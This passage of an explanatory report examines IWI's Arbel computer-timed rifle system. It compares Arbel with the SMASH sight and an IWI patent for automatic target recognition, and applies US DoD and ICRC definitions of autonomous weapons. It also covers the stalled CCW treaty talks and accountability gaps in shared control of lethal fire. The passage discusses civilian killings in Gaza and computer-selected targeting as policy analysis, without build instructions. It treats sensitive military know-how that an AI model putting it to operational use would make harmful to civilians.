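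The disagreement therefore depends largely on how civilians come to be shot. If, as a hypothetical example, Arbel halved the number of civilians hit by stray rounds and raised the number hit by aimed fire by half, the total would fall only if stray rounds had previously caused more than half of these casualties. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for Gaza.

The overall death toll is of limited help here because it combines deaths from bombs, shells and bullets. Amnesty, citing the Palestinian health ministry, put it at more than 73,000 by July 2026 and wrote that the vast majority were civilians. Amnesty also found that some of the Palestinians killed after the ceasefire of October 2025 died because Israeli forces enforced the "yellow line", a shifting boundary that closed nearly 60% of Gaza to Palestinians. This finding is more relevant, because if soldiers fire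 on people for crossing a line, better accuracy does not protect them. But Amnesty does not specify which weapons killed them. Israel denies that it deliberately targets civilians and rejects Amnesty's conclusion that it has committed genocide.

Amnesty International wrote that media and investigative outlets suspect Israeli forces of having used Negevs against civilians in several instances. Its only reference for this is a June 2025 CNN investigation, which found evidence of Israeli gunfire in a deadly shooting near an aid site in Gaza. Sylvia told Middle East Eye that the IDF had routinely targeted children with small arms, but the article gives no cases to support that statement.

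None of this evidence involves Arbel. Amnesty's passage is about the Negev in general, and most Negevs presumably have an ordinary trigger. Arbel makes a Negev fire more slowly, so a sound recording might help investigators recognise the system. However, no published investigation of a shooting in Gaza is known to have identified it.

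## What the soldier decides and what the computer decides

A soldier firing an ordinary rifle in semi-automatic mode decides which target to shoot at, where to aim, when to start firing, when to fire each further round and when to stop. Arbel takes over only the timing of the rounds after the first. Smartshooter's SMASH, a rifle sight with a camera and a computer, times the first round as well. In June 2024 IWI received a patent on a firearm whose computer would also recognise targets.

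| Decision | Ordinary rifle (semi-automatic) | Arbel rifle | SMASH sight | Firearm in IWI's 2024 patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, by locking the sight onto it | Computer, among the things the soldier points the weapon towards |
| Aiming | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier, with help from the sight | Soldier points; computer works out whether a round would hit |
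| Starting to fire | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier pulls the trigger; computer releases the round | Soldier alone or soldier and computer, depending on the mode |
| Timing later rounds | Soldier | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Stopping | Soldier, by not pulling again | Soldier, by letting go | Soldier, by letting go | Soldier, by letting go |

In Arbel mode, the computer's control over when a round fires can also determine whether it fires. If the soldier releases the trigger before the rifle is steady enough, the next round does not fire, so the soldier does not fully control how many rounds a trigger pull produces. The soldier also has to release the trigger to prevent the next round, as in automatic fire, whereas in semi-automatic fire the rifle fires only one round per pull.

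Arbel takes less control away from the soldier on the Negev, because the mechanism of any machine gun already sets the interval between rounds. The gunner can still fire short bursts by releasing the trigger.

### SMASH and its use by the IDF

With SMASH, the soldier locks the sight onto a target, pulls the trigger and keeps the weapon pointed at the target. The computer releases a round only while the sight is locked on, a contrast Breaking Defense drew with Arbel. Because SMASH has a camera, it can hold back a steady but badly aimed shot that Arbel would fire. The camera also makes a different error possible, since the computer would time the shot for the wrong person if the lock slipped to someone nearby.

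The Israeli army has used SMASH in Gaza. Daily Alert's *Israel Deploys New Military Artificial Intelligence in Gaza War*, a digest of a report by the news agency AFP, quotes a senior Israeli defence official as saying that the sight "helps our soldiers to intercept drones" and turns every regular soldier, "even a blind soldier", into a sniper. The official exaggerates, since a soldier has to see the target to lock onto it. According to StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2026), the Israeli military tested SMASH with infantry and special operations troops and approved it. Neither account establishes whether soldiers in Gaza also used the sight against people.

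### IWI's target-recognition patent

The patent *Firearm with automatic target acquiring and shooting* (Herskowitz, Sobol and Shneorson, 2024) describes a weapon with sensors that view the scene ahead and a computer that picks out "legitimate targets" "without user intervention". While the soldier holds the trigger, the computer keeps searching for targets and fires when the weapon points at one. IWI first applied for the patent in Israel in November 2019, and the United States granted it about two months after Arbel's launch.

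The American application, *Firearm with Automatic Target Acquiring and Shooting* (2021), describes the division of work in more detail, though the granted claims may differ. In one mode, the first round fires as soon as the soldier pulls the trigger, whatever the weapon is pointing at. The computer then infers what the soldier was aiming at and fires later rounds only at targets it recognises. In another mode, it applies the same restriction to the first round.

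The inventors also leave open whether the computer must keep to the targets it identified at the start of the trigger pull. They give the example of a hunter who misses a rabbit and follows it with the trigger held. The computer could either ignore other rabbits that appear later or be allowed to fire at any of them. This choice matters more for human control than who times the first round, because if the computer may fire at any rabbit, the hunter chooses only a direction and a type of animal rather than a particular rabbit.

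The manufacturer could program the types of target in advance, or the user could add them by pointing the weapon at examples. For a soldier, the inventors suggest vehicles, drones and enemy soldiers as legitimate targets, and soldiers in the user's own uniform as an example of what the weapon should not shoot. That exception addresses friendly fire, but the laws of war also protect civilians and fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded. Uniforms are a poor way to identify any of these people, especially when the enemy often fights without one.

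No source shows this technology in Arbel, which has no camera to supply the images. The application mentions the Negev as a weapon the invention could suit, but never mentions Arbel. It also mentions neural networks, so "AI" could accurately describe this design, though the evidence does not support using the label for Arbel. The two projects share an inventor, Shneorson, who also worked on both shot-timing patents. This is evidence that IWI is interested in target recognition, but it does not show that any IWI product has it.

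### How the official definitions apply

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has the most detailed official definitions. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, a term unrelated to semi-automatic fire, is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may automate other parts of the attack, including "timing of when to fire", "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets".

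That phrase describes Arbel closely. The soldier selects the target and the computer affects only the timing, so under this directive Arbel would be semi-autonomous at most. The directive might not cover Arbel at all, because it excludes "unguided munitions", such as rifle bullets. It is unclear from the text whether that exclusion extends to a rifle that uses a computer to time its shots. If it does not, Arbel would have to meet requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, including realistic testing, a legal review and a design that lets operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the American military, which IWI hopes to sell to, but not the IDF.

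SMASH also fits the semi-autonomous category as long as the soldier chooses what to lock onto. The patented firearm's classification depends on the mode. If the computer keeps to the target the soldier first aimed at, the firearm could reasonably be called semi-autonomous. If the computer may fire at any recognised target that comes into view, the firearm looks autonomous, because the department does not accept "a general class of targets" as something an operator has selected. The soldier's ability to let go of the trigger would not change this, because the department counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further input.

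The directive's wording may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes this as an order to "rewrite" the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version has been found, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. Some critics expect looser rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a Pentagon memo on AI had apparently already removed a requirement concerning operators' judgment. Its criticism concerns autonomous weapons in general, not Arbel.

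The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, uses a shorter definition. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The ICRC explains that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

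Arbel fits this description in one respect, since a soldier in Arbel mode does not know exactly when the next round will fire, but the soldier does know what the rifle is pointing at. Arbel also has no target profile to match against the surroundings, so it appears to fall outside the ICRC's definition too.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The UN Secretary-General had called for binding rules by 2026. The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was the last major chance before the deadline to start negotiating them under the convention.

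The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol, to be finished by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, but the agreed wording supports his main point that nobody is yet committed to binding rules.

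Many states support such rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Mills (2026) puts the number above 100 in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. Mills also says Israel opposes a binding treaty, along with Russia and the United States. Løvold, whose account is much fuller, blames only Russia and the United States, so Israel's part in the outcome is less certain.

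Even a strong treaty with a definition like the ICRC's would probably not have covered Arbel, though it could well have covered some modes of the firearm described in the 2024 patent.

### Concerns about shared control

A weapon can fall outside these definitions and still raise problems of human control. Few people have discussed such problems with Arbel, but an all4shooters interviewer asked Semion what happens if the system acts against the user's intentions. Semion replied that "all engagement decisions", along with full responsibility for aiming, stay with the user. He added that Arbel works only while the soldier holds the trigger and never overrides the shooter's intent. This is a good answer to the fear that Arbel chooses whom to shoot, and it fits everything known about the design, but it is less complete on the timing of shots.

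Under the 2021 patent's rule, a single trigger pull may cover several points of aim. IWI has not confirmed that Arbel uses that rule, though Semion's remarks about switching targets fit it. A soldier who turns from one attacker to another has chosen both, but the weapon could fire during the turn, while the barrel is passing a comrade or a bystander. This could happen because motion sensors may not be able to distinguish a smooth swing from the tracking of a drone. No source makes this criticism of Arbel.

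This could happen even though Semion said the rifle fires only when it is "stable and properly aimed", because the computer cannot check the aim. The Department of Defense would class such a shot as an "unintended engagement", meaning force against somebody the operator did not intend to attack. Soldiers could avoid it by taking their finger off the trigger between targets, as ordinary weapons training requires. Semion appealed to that training when he said Arbel does not replace "shooter discipline". But IWI also promotes Arbel as a way to keep the trigger pulled and concentrate on the target, and soldiers under stress may find it hard to do both.

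The scene may also change before a delayed round is fired. IWI has not published the length of the delays, but Semion's figure of four to five rounds in two to three seconds implies gaps of roughly half a second to a second. Somebody running at 4 m/s covers two to four metres in that time. The soldier can release the trigger, but people take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, so the soldier probably can't stop a round if a bystander runs into the line of fire less than a quarter of a second before it is fired.

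How serious this is depends on what Arbel is compared with. Automatic rifles commonly fire more than ten rounds a second, so two or three can leave before the soldier reacts, and Arbel's slower single shots give the soldier more control. In careful semi-automatic fire the soldier also needs time to react, but makes a new decision for each shot, whereas in Arbel mode the soldier agrees to the shot in advance without knowing exactly when it will come. Releasing the trigger stops the fire, as IWI says, so the soldier can deal with most changes in the scene. The remaining danger is greatest at close range among moving people. It is much smaller when the target is a drone in an open sky, although bullets that miss the drone still fall to the ground.

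The same gap between decision and shot could lead to disputes about responsibility. Semion assigned "proper aim and safe engagement" to the user, but the user does not fully control when the rifle fires. If a round hit a bystander and the soldier said the rifle had fired later than expected, investigators would want to know where the barrel was pointing, how it was moving and whether the soldier was still holding the trigger. The 2021 application for the target-recognising firearm includes a recorder that could help investigate a shooting. Semion did not mention one for Arbel in his interview with all4shooters.

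In most cases the soldier would probably still be responsible, because anyone who holds the trigger in Arbel mode knows that more rounds will follow, as in automatic fire. The army would share responsibility if it had not trained its soldiers to expect the delay, and the manufacturer might be liable if a fault caused the weapon to fire after the soldier had let go of the trigger.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually consider much longer gaps between a person's decision to attack and the weapon firing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a group of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts them one by one and breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. This argument applies only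 weakly to Arbel because the user is still looking at the target when the weapon fires.

The last concern is that small additions could lead to automatic target choice. Arbel's computer already times the shots, and adding target recognition would bring it close to the firearm in the 2024 patent. This step could be easier to accept if the weapon recognised only drones, since it would not choose people to shoot. The ICRC similarly wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people but would allow some others under strict limits. However, a software change could later allow the same kind of equipment to recognise people. IWI's assurances about the present product do not establish what a later version will do.

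IWI has announced no Arbel model with target recognition, and there are reasons not to expect one. Arbel has no camera, so it works with any sight and adds little weight, which helps IWI sell it. Buyers who want a computer that follows the target can already choose SMASH, which still leaves the choice of target to the soldier.

The general worry about gradual automation is better supported. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously, and that only military policy keeps a human decision in the process. Under the American directive, with limited exceptions, senior officials must approve a weapon with even one autonomous mode before formal development and again before it enters service, even if it is a modified version of a non-autonomous one. An American version of Arbel with automatic target choice would probably need that approval. Other countries set their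 own rules, and Mhajne (2023), in *Israel's AI Revolution*, argued that Israel's record shows the danger of leaving each state to regulate itself. She was writing about surveillance and armed drones, before Arbel's launch, but her argument would apply to a rifle that chose its own targets.
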